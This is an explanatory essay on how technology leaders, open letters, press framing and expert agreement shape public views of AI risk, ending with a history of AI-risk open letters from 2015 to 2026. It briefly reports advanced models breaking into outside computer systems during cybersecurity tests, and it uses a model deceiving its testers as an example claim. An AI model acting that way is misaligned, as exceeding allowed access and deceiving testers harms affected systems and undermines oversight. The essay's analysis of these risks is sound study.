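# Who Sets the Narrative on AI Risk: Technology Leaders, Expert Agreement and Public Statements

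## What it means to set the agenda on AI risk

"AI risk" is a loose name for the harms that artificial intelligence may cause, from a hiring program that turns down qualified women to the extinction of humanity. Few people can judge the larger dangers for themselves. They learn about these mostly from the heads of AI companies, letters signed by researchers and engineers, and press coverage of both.

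Several rival accounts of the danger of AI appeared in late July 2026. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rallied companies behind open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. On 27 July Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, called for mandatory safety testing. On 28 July Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for giving everyone access to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The same day, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down.

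Axios' *AI's manifesto war* calls the manifestos "competing theories of danger". The Trump administration was close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced AI systems, and each manifesto writer wanted a say in which risks that review would put first. Communication researchers call this agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues people think about, as distinct from what they conclude about them.

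### The Chapel Hill study

The term "agenda-setting" comes from a small study of the 1968 US presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). The study started from an earlier remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and interviewed 100 people who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, presumably the voters most open to campaign news. Each person named the two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, the researchers coded the political content of the nine sources that supplied nearly all the town's campaign news: four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*,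 *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS.

McCombs and Shaw then compared the emphasis the press gave each main issue with the emphasis voters gave it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones. The researchers also tested the rival idea that people mostly take in news about the candidate they already like. Among the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate, priorities fitted the news as a whole better than the news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons.

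Those correlations are less reliable than they look, because the study's tables name only five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights). The study also compared voters as a group with the press as a group, without matching individual voters' concerns to the papers they read. For single outlets, the correlation ranged from 0.96 for major stories in the *New York Times* down to 0.30 for those in *Time* and *Newsweek*. Nor does a correlation show whether the press influenced voters or voters influenced the press. McCombs and Shaw conceded that they had not proved an effect, but argued that hardly anyone sees a national campaign at first hand, and that Chapel Hill's voters were unlikely to have influenced the nine outlets because none came from the town.

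Many researchers copied the design, but ten years later *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) described the result as "considerable confusion". Scholars still disagreed about whether anyone had shown an effect and in which direction it ran. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) called the evidence from scores of studies mixed but generally supportive of a positive correlation, and often of a causal one. Two of the three had run the original study, so they were not neutral judges. They found the clearest support for issues that most people don't experience directly, such as foreign policy.

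People have direct experience of some AI risks but not others. Someone may lose work to a language model, or get a wrong answer from one, and form a view without reading the news. Nobody has lived through an AI system permanently escaping human control. If the older pattern of agenda-setting holds for AI, public statements can most easily set the agenda on the risks where the audience has the least experience to check them against.

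### Attributes, frames and cues

News coverage also emphasizes some features of an issue over others, and researchers call the effect of that choice second-level agenda-setting. Weaver and colleagues describe how, between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2 percent to more than a third, while the crime rate fell. Public concern correlated at 0.70 with the amount of newspaper crime coverage and at 0.78 with the number of stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person. The papers' emphasis on that threat may have helped make crime a greater public concern.

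The nearest equivalent for AI among recent studies concerns medicine. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, all from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The tone was mostly positive and became more positive over time. When the writers and video makers mentioned risk, they mostly meant poor information, and they rarely explained that a language model generates its answers instead of looking them up. A regular reader would have seen that a medical chatbot can get facts wrong, but much less about bias or about doctors losing the habit of judging for themselves. The study did not measure what audiences took away from this content.

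Agenda-building is the process by which companies, experts, campaigners and officials get an issue in front of journalists. The July exchange is an example. A Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weights model about as good as the best American ones, and reports followed that US officials were considering a ban on such models. Huang responded to the reports with his letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied to the letter and to people who had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Each reply gave reporters a new story, and so did the question of who had not signed Huang's letter. Constantin (2026) used the headline *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, although Axios later counted OpenAI among the companies Huang had rallied.

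Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes or remedies stand out. Coverage of the employees' statement shows how much a headline can change the framing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, kept close to that wording. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, wrote of "an AI slowdown plan". ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a wire story from CNN, presented the request for the option to slow down as a demand to do so. Anyone who read only that headline would think the employees wanted AI development to slow down at once.

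Scholars disagree about whether framing is the same as second-level agenda-setting. Weaver and colleagues report the argument that the two differ because agenda-setting makes a subject come to mind more easily, whereas a frame changes how people interpret what they hear about it. Comparisons illustrate the difference. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, likened the race to build self-improving AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, wrote of the brothers in a bicycle shop who believed people could fly. Both men were drawing attention to the same technology, but people expect governments to control reactors and not bicycle shops.

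An elite cue is a prominent person's stated position that others use as a shortcut in forming their own. Most readers cannot assess whether AI research is about to be automated, but they can see that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed a warning about it. Specialists also pass cues along. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, mentioned in her comment on the July statement that prominent AI leaders had publicly backed the ability to slow down. People at the same company can also give conflicting cues. Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, which came out on the day Zuckerberg published his case for spreading the technology as widely as possible.

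### What the phrase refers to

People use "AI risk" to mean at least five different things. The first is losing control of systems more capable than their makers, which at worst ends in human extinction. The second is deliberate misuse, such as attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. The other three are mass job loss, discrimination and surveillance by systems already in use, and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. These dangers differ in whom they would hurt, what kind of evidence exists for them and how soon they might arrive, though some are already happening and others may never happen.

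*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts with very different accounts of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, expects a system with the wrong goals to "disempower and wipe out humanity", and wants governments to halt or strictly limit development. The technology investor Marc Andreessen sees stagnation as the enemy and regulation as part of it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of the industry, focuses on present harm to marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse a technology outright.

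One text per camp is enough to identify the positions, but not to show how many people hold each one. It also misses concerns that the camps share. Amodei's main worry in his July post was that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. Zuckerberg objected to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". Although Axios has reason to put the two men on opposite sides, both fear power in too few hands and disagree about whose hands those would be.

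Defining "AI risk" is a way of setting the agenda, because each definition calls for a different remedy. A review that tests new models for hacking skill will not catch a loan program that discriminates, and a rule on hiring software does not address loss of control. Someone who settles the definition early rules out many policies without winning an argument about any of them. Zuckerberg did this openly in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports. He wrote that the defining question is not whether superintelligence will exist "but who will have access to it". Accepting that framing means setting aside the question of whether anyone should build it.

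Concern about one AI risk does not have to reduce concern about another, and a government can regulate hiring software and test frontier models in the same year. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that competing narratives narrow the range of policies officials consider, but they base this on the texts themselves and do not trace any particular decision to a particular narrative.

### Who competes to define it

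Lab leaders are the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. They usually hold that AI will do enormous good if someone manages its dangers, but they disagree about who should. They are also competing to sell products, and a rule that one company could tolerate might ruin another. The engineers who work for them talk more about the pace of progress, which they see before the public does. The engineers' pay and careers depend on the same companies. The two groups overlap, since Amodei and several other founders and executives signed the employees' statement.

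Academic researchers have no common position. Some have argued for years that machines smarter than people could end humanity, while others study bias and surveillance and reject such forecasts as speculation. Their grants and reputations depend on which of these problems looks urgent. Campaign groups divide along similar lines, and they need the public to care about the harm they exist to fight in order to keep receiving donations. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, predictions of AI doom shape what gets funded in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Its donors want to have picked the right cause. Investors such as Andreessen back the opposite view and stand to profit if rules stay light.

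Journalists seldom campaign for one definition of AI risk, but they choose what gets published. McCombs and Shaw noted that a newspaper of their day used only about 15 percent of the material available to it, and a reporter who needs readers has reason to prefer conflict and famous names. Officials tend to treat AI as a matter of national security and competition with China as well as safety. They will take the blame for a disaster and also for falling behind. Only they can write one group's definition of the risk into law.

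### Agreement, arrangement and truth

Disputes about these statements tend to mix up three questions that require different evidence: whether experts agree, whether someone arranged the agreement, and whether the claim is true.

To find out whether experts agree, someone has to survey a representative sample of them, including those who would say no. A petition counts only the people who said yes. To find out whether someone arranged the agreement, one needs to know who drafted the text, who invited the signatories and whether anyone paid or pressured them. Part of this is on record for the July statement, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company's researchers had helped to shape it. His account does not show whether the signatories already believed what they signed, and it is not evidence about whether AI development will outrun human control.

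The answers can come in any combination. Experts may agree sincerely, with nobody organising them, and still be wrong because they all rely on the same poor evidence, while a well-funded campaign may be right. Critics of a letter often conclude that its claim is false because someone organised it, and supporters often conclude that it is true because many people signed. Whether the claim is true depends on what AI systems do and on what people do with them. By the time Axios drew up its list of manifestos, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that some of their advanced models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents would be evidence of danger even if nobody had signed a public statement.

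## When agreement or a warning counts as evidence

Most people cannot judge the larger dangers of AI for themselves, so they look at how many experts agree and whether the person giving the warning has a reason to exaggerate. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have worked out fairly precisely when these shortcuts are sound.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in France in 1785. The theorem applies to a group voting on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and each is right or wrong independently of the others, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single member. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

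Suppose each of three judges is independently right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who errs. A majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With 11 such judges, this rises to about 75 percent, and with 101, to about 98 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likens the judges to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, a bias that is almost sure to show with enough tosses.

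The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than its members when each is wrong more often than right. If each of 101 judges is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time. Nobody has shown that people who work on AI do better than chance on questions about its long-run dangers, though it would be strange if their knowledge gave them no advantage.

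Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they are still not independent if they have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or picked up the same concepts. In that case, when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose a crowd of judges shares the same evidence, which points the right way in 80 percent of cases, and each judge then answers correctly 70 percent of the time. In the other 20 percent the evidence misleads, and each judge is right only 30 percent of the time. A single judge is therefore right 62 percent of the time. The majority of a very large crowd is right 80 percent of the time and can never do better, because when the evidence misleads, adding members makes a wrong majority more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), who proved a theorem of this kind, concluded that "large crowds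 are fallible but better than small groups".

People who worry about AI share much of their evidence with one another, including test results and many arguments. The same is true of people who think the worry is overblown. Another difficulty is that all the existing evidence may fail to settle the question, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls underdetermination. Whether people lose control of some future AI system depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, and experts cannot infer those decisions from today's data, however many experts there are.

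Agreement also supports vague claims better than precise ones. Climate scientists can tell that temperatures will rise much more easily than they can tell that the rise will be exactly 2.3 degrees. Similarly, wide agreement that advanced AI is dangerous would lend little support to any particular date or percentage.

### How many independent opinions a letter contains

A simple formula gives a feel for what dependence costs. Treat each expert's opinion as a measurement with some error in it. Averaging n measurements with independent errors divides the variance of the error (its typical squared size) by n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance shrinks only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of its original size. The number of independent measurements that would do equally well is therefore

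effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler give this formula in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and describe the resulting upper bounds as "remarkably low". One early headline about the July statement by AI company employees put the number of signatories at 1,134. If r is 0.05, which most researchers would regard as a negligible correlation, those signatories count as about 20 independent opinions. If r is 0.2, they count as about 5. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.05, doubling the number of similar signatories would add less than a fifth of one opinion.

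Combining this with Condorcet's theorem is a little rough, because the theorem concerns votes, not numerical estimates. If judges are independent and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 1,134 would almost always be right. The majority would be right about 83 percent of the time in a group of 21, and about 68 percent of the time in a group of 5.

These values of r are illustrations. Nobody has measured the correlation for people who sign letters about AI, and it would be hard to measure without knowing the truth they are trying to estimate. For other fields, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites an average correlation of 0.60 between the forecasts of thirteen *Time* magazine managers and sales staff who were predicting the magazine's advertising pages. Studies of sports forecasting found correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, and studies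 of medical judgement between 0.76 and 0.79. These figures shouldn't go straight into the formula, because forecasts can also be correlated when they are accurate. Two forecasters who are always right agree perfectly, but in Clemen and Winkler's model it is correlation between errors that weakens the evidence.

The formula also assumes that every pair of opinions is equally correlated, which is false of any real letter. Two engineers on the same team probably have far more in common than an engineer in San Francisco and a statistician in Nairobi. Broomell and Budescu describe Robin Hogarth's earlier result that an additional expert who lowers the average correlation in a group can be worth more than one who is individually more accurate. Readers of a letter would therefore learn more from knowing how varied the signatories are than from seeing their number grow.

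### How an outsider can judge experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could choose sensibly between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't check the premises. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman thinks this is a legitimate, though weak, sign of greater expertise. Quick, polished answers are a less reliable sign, since people can be coached to give them. This is a concern with AI because some of the best-known people speaking about it are chief executives, whose job includes public speaking.

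Goldman's main example about the agreement of others is a guru with slavish followers. If an expert would endorse a claim 60 percent of the time when it is true and 40 percent when it is false, her endorsement multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The endorsement of a second, equally reliable expert who works independently multiplies them by 1.5 again. A blind follower would repeat the first expert's view whether it was true or false, so his agreement multiplies the odds by 1/1 and adds nothing. A follower who repeats her view only 80 percent of the time also adds nothing if he does so equally often when she is right and when she is wrong, because 0.8/0.8 is still 1. His agreement is further evidence only if he would have been less likely to agree had she been wrong.

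So experts who influence one another can still add to the evidence. An expert who looks for flaws in a colleague's argument for AI risk before being persuaded has tested the argument, unlike someone who simply follows the colleague. In *When experts disagree*, Coady thinks Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is false in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle can certainly have exceptions. If people choose carefully whom to follow, the fact that many of them chose the same leader is some evidence about the leader.

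An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because a novice who consults a second expert from the same field will meet the same bias. AI safety researchers could have this problem, and so could those doing the commercial research they criticise.

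Goldman places most hope in track records. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to tell. A novice who waits can therefore confirm that an astronomer knows things the novice doesn't. Some forecasts about AI can be checked in the same way. The public can now give credit to anyone who said five years ago that models would learn to break into computer systems. But the most important forecast is that humanity will permanently lose control of AI, and by the time anyone could confirm that, it would be too late to use the information. A year without such a loss also doesn't refute a forecaster who gave no date. A good record of predicting what AI systems will be able to do is the best available substitute, but a person could be right about that and wrong about whether anyone will keep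 those systems under control.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake for novices to try to settle disputes between experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that a novice who tries won't reliably end up with a better-justified view.

### When knowledge explains a consensus

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Boaz Miller (2013) asks what best explains a consensus among experts. The idea that shared knowledge is only one of several competing explanations comes from an earlier paper by Aviezer Tucker, *The epistemic significance of consensus*. The main alternatives Miller names are that the experts were lucky, that something misled them all, or that they agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth.

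Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation for agreement among experts when three conditions hold together. The experts must mean the same thing and apply the same standards of evidence. Different lines of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion. The experts who agree must also be socially diverse, with different backgrounds and financial ties. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

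Miller discusses the consensus document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo as an example of agreement without shared meaning. According to one study of the document, delegates could agree because terms such as "family planning" stayed open to different readings. "AI risk" is at least as open to interpretation, because people use it for many different dangers, so two signatures under the same sentence may show only that both people are worried.

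The second condition is more promising for AI, at least in part. Laboratory tests, accidents and theoretical arguments about how training works all support the modest claim that models can behave in ways their makers did not want. The larger claim, that this will end in catastrophe, depends much more on argument and analogy, and its lines of evidence are fewer and less independent of each other.

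Miller uses a thought experiment to show why diversity also matters. In it, you learn that scientists agree passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that several kinds of studies support them. Then you discover that tobacco companies funded all the studies. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than the truth of the claim does. A letter signed only by employees of AI companies, or only by people whose salaries come from donors worried about AI, would be open to the same suspicion.

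Mixing people with different interests does not always solve this. For about thirty years doctors wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was usually a bacterium. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, accepted physiology made the stomach seem too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These causes were largely unrelated, but they all favored the acid theory. Similarly, an executive who wants the product to seem powerful, a campaigner who needs donations and an official who wants a larger role could all endorse the same warning about AI for different bad reasons.

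The historian of science Naomi Oreskes puts more weight on how a community reaches its consensus. Harvard University's *Why Trust Science?* summarises her book as arguing that scientific claims earn trust because specialists vet them rigorously, and that consensus is a crucial sign that a matter is settled. Technology and Society's *Book Review* reports that Oreskes treats trust as a matter of degree, which should fall as a community departs from the ideal of diverse people giving each other's views a fair hearing. In an extract in Science Friday's *Why Should We Trust Science?*, she recommends looking for consensus in peer-reviewed literature, not in the press or on social media.

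An open letter is weak evidence by that standard, even when distinguished scientists sign it. Nobody referees a letter, and the signatories don't have to respond to critics before it appears. Surveys of AI experts avoid some of the problems with letters, but they also collect unvetted opinions. Peer review works well for a claim such as "this model deceived its testers in a third of trials". It can make a forecast about the next twenty years clearer and better argued, but it can't confirm the forecast the way replicating an experiment confirms a result.

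### What a motive does to a warning

A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose that before hearing from anyone, you think there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100. If the speaker would warn you in 90 percent of those, you would hear 90 true warnings.

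If the speaker benefits from warning you, they might also do so in 60 percent of the 900 safe cases, which makes 540 false alarms. Only 90 of the 630 warnings are then true, so hearing one should raise your belief from 10 percent to about 14 percent. If warning you hurts the speaker in some way, they might do so in only 10 percent of the safe cases. There are then 90 false alarms and 90 true warnings, so your belief should rise to 50 percent.

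| Speaker's situation | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning pays | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Warning costs | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Warning costs so much that the speaker often stays silent | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Speaker warns regardless | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The third row describes an employee who is afraid of losing their job. Fear makes the employee less likely to speak in either case, but the ratio between the two chances is still nine to one, so the warning is as informative as before. The employee's silence, however, is much less reassuring than silence from someone who would speak freely.

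Goldman's point about followers also applies here. After the warning against the speaker's own interests has raised your confidence to 50 percent, a second speaker in the same position would raise it to 90 percent if they judged independently, but would leave it at 50 percent if they merely repeated the first.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the listener cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information, though less of it as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. Suppose the true level of danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an expert who knows it wants the public to act as if it were 0.1 higher. The public knows this and would discount any exact figure, so the expert would exaggerate to compensate. Under the model's standard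 assumptions, the expert can credibly convey at most whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If the gap between the true level and the one the expert wants the public to act on is 0.25 or more, nothing the expert says is informative.

A statement is stronger evidence of what the speaker believes when the speaker gives something up. A company that delays a profitable product because of a danger gives better evidence of its concern than one that only describes the danger. Testimony against interest has similar force because it would harm the speaker if people believed it, so few people would offer it without thinking it true. American courts apply this idea when they admit certain second-hand statements that were damaging to the person who made them. In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), Peter Sandman, who advised organisations on how to talk about risk, similarly suggested persuading sceptics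 by finding an expert who leans the other way.

It is often hard to tell whether a speaker stands to gain or lose from a statement about AI risk. A chief executive who calls AI dangerous may be inviting rules that would hurt the company. The same remark may also impress investors with the product's power, or help bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. An employee who loses money by speaking out may gain the admiration of friends. Calling a speaker "self-interested" or "brave" doesn't settle whether 60 percent or 10 percent is closer to the truth for that person, which is a question of fact.

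A speaker's motive for giving a warning does not prove that the warning is false. Even the warning from the speaker who profited by it raised belief from 10 percent to 14. At worst, ordinarily, the speaker would have given the same warning whether or not there was a danger, and belief stays where it was. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to give it when there was no danger, and a wish for money or attention doesn't usually have that effect. Critics who show that an executive profits from alarm give the public a good reason to disregard the executive's word, but the public still has to look at any other evidence. The same is true when executives profit from telling people not to worry.

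### When public statements differ from private views

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people say what they think, or at least that one can estimate how often they don't. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly misrepresenting one's views because of social or career pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people weigh the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the penalties for it, and that these penalties usually shrink as more people speak. He used this to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents.

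Public opinion can be misleading, as an example of a kind introduced by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. Ten employees all privately believe that their company is being reckless. One will say so alone, another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. The first person speaks, and within a week all ten have spoken. But if the second employee waits for two colleagues instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. Private opinion is the same in both cases, but an outsider would see ten critics in the first and would take the only critic in the second for a crank.

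In the 1970s, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a related process, which she called the spiral of silence. She argued that people notice which opinions are gaining support, partly through the media. Those who think their side is losing stay silent for fear of isolation, which makes it look weaker and silences more of them. To measure this, she asked people whether they would discuss a controversial subject with a stranger on a long train journey. Later researchers who pooled many such studies found only a weak link between feeling outnumbered and staying quiet, so the spiral is better thought of as one of several pressures than as a law.

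These pressures can lead people to hide their agreement or pretend to agree. A worried engineer may keep quiet at a company where colleagues find talk of extinction embarrassing. Engineers may also sign a letter without being worried themselves if everybody at their company seems to think the danger is obvious. Miller treats consensus as acceptance, meaning that the members of a group let a claim stand as the group's position without each having to believe it. Some people probably sign letters in this way, because they think the letter is broadly right and don't want to hold everyone up over a sentence or two they dislike.

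### Organised and orchestrated agreement

Almost every public statement with many signatories needed an organiser. Organising agreement means gathering and publishing views that people already held, whereas orchestrating it means producing or exaggerating agreement through pressure, payment, selective invitation or misleading presentation.

Miller gives two clear historical examples of orchestrated agreement. Soviet biologists endorsed Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation when those who refused risked the Gulag. That kind of pressure is easy to recognise, at least from abroad. In a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation, leading geneticists presented a united front although they disagreed considerably about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they doubted that the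 public could cope with uncertainty. Nobody had threatened or bribed them to hide their disagreement, and most of them would probably have called their reasons responsible.

An outsider can look for several signs:

| Where to look | Signs of organised agreement | Signs of orchestrated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier statements | Many signatories had said similar things before the text existed | Many signatories took up the position only when they signed |
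| Invitations | The organisers disclose whom they approached and how many declined | The organisers approach likely supporters and present them as a cross-section |
| Jobs and money | Refusing costs nothing | An employer or funder rewards signing or punishes refusal |
| Drafting and funding | The drafters and funders are public | The drafters or funders hide their part |
| Disagreement | Signatories voice reservations openly | The organisers know of serious reservations and conceal them |
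| Publicity | Press releases keep to the text | Press releases attribute stronger views to the signatories |

No single sign is decisive. Experts sometimes change their minds for good reasons shortly before they sign something, and a campaigner with no money will begin by writing to friends. An employer's help with a statement is especially hard to interpret. It may make signing feel safe for employees who already agreed, or it may signal to the others what management expects of them. An anonymous poll of the same workforce would help to distinguish these effects. If many signatories disowned the text in the poll, some of them probably signed under pressure. The poll might also show that many people who had not signed endorsed the text, in which case the signatures understated how far the employees agreed.

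## Open letters on AI risk from 2015 to early 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, organised five of the seven statements in the table below. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three colleagues founded FLI in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the shortest statement, and three other nonprofits organised the call for "red lines". Employees of AI companies wrote their own letters in 2024 and in July 2026.

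| Date | Statement | Organiser | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter | FLI | More research on making AI safe and useful | Over 150 at launch |
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles | FLI | 23 guidelines for AI research and use | 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, 3,923 others |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | FLI | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
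| May 2023 | One-sentence statement | Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Over 350 at launch |
| September 2025 | Call for red lines | CeSIA, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI | International limits on AI, agreed by the end of 2026 | Over 200 at launch |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | FLI | A prohibition until two conditions hold | 134,015 by June 2026 |
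| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | FLI | 33 principles on control, power, children, liberty and liability | 908 named people and 313 organisations by December 2026 |

The signature totals are hard to compare because anyone could add a name to the pause letter, whereas the Center for AI Safety published only the names it considered notable.

### Research priorities and principles

FLI drafted the 2015 letter and circulated it at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, before publishing it on 12 January. Two of the most famous signatories, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. The letter was four paragraphs long, and a twelve-page companion document listed research questions, such as how to verify that a system does what its designers intended. The companion document raised the possibility of losing control to a superintelligence only near the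 end.

Tegmark reportedly wanted a letter that would suit both people who saw superintelligence as a grave threat and people like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name. Both could sign, because supporting research into a danger doesn't require believing in it. The BBC headlined its story "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the letter recommended more research. Musk gave FLI $10 million for a grant programme, and the first round paid $7 million to 37 projects, so the signatories quickly got some of what they had asked for.

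In 2017, more than 100 researchers, executives and scholars met at Asilomar in California to agree on principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept only the principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported. One of these is that people should plan for AI's risks, including existential ones, in proportion to "their expected impact". Someone who expects no impact can accept this principle without supporting any planning. Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, signed the principles, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

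FLI later made more use of this agreement than some signatories could have expected. The pause letter quoted another of the "widely-endorsed" principles, on the care that advanced AI would need, said that nobody was taking such care, and called for a halt. LeCun, who had accepted the premise in 2017, publicly rejected the letter.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. FLI asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules.

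According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when someone asked them to sign. They could only accept or reject the text, and some signed despite reservations. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, said the letter wasn't perfect "but the spirit is right". Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed the call for a six-month pause but said he didn't think such a pause was the best idea. The institute replied that it had never expected complete agreement. That is reasonable, but it means readers can't treat the signature total as the number of people who wanted a pause.

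FLI wanted the pause to be "verifiable", but Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter gave no method for verifying it. Two days later, FLI suggested a limit on the total computation in a training run, a quantity most researchers accepted as a rough measure of a model's power.

The worst embarrassment was the false signatures. FLI had shared the letter with journalists under embargo, but somebody posted it on social media early, while the signature form was accepting names without checking them. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found Sam Altman and Bill Gates near the top of the list, though neither had signed. Altman's name was especially confusing because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop work. FLI removed both names and said it had tightened its vetting, but Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Asia Business Daily's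 *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports two more false names, Xi Jinping and LeCun. Commenters under *FLI open letter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared this with an earlier petition whose organisers had checked each name before adding it, which delayed the list by an hour or two but kept a number of fakes off it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then stopped displaying new names until its staff could catch up. At the end of March it reported signatures from more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, while press reports put the entire list at about 1,800 names, so outsiders couldn't check the larger figures. FLI now confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review each name. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has also contacted the person directly or found a public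 statement of support. These checks can establish that a person signed, but not that they read the letter closely or know anything about AI.

No leading lab paused. FLI took credit for some political action, including a UNESCO appeal for governments to adopt an ethical framework for AI. It also noted that another nonprofit, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked the US Federal Trade Commission that same week to stop new GPT releases. The center had probably begun that complaint before the letter appeared.

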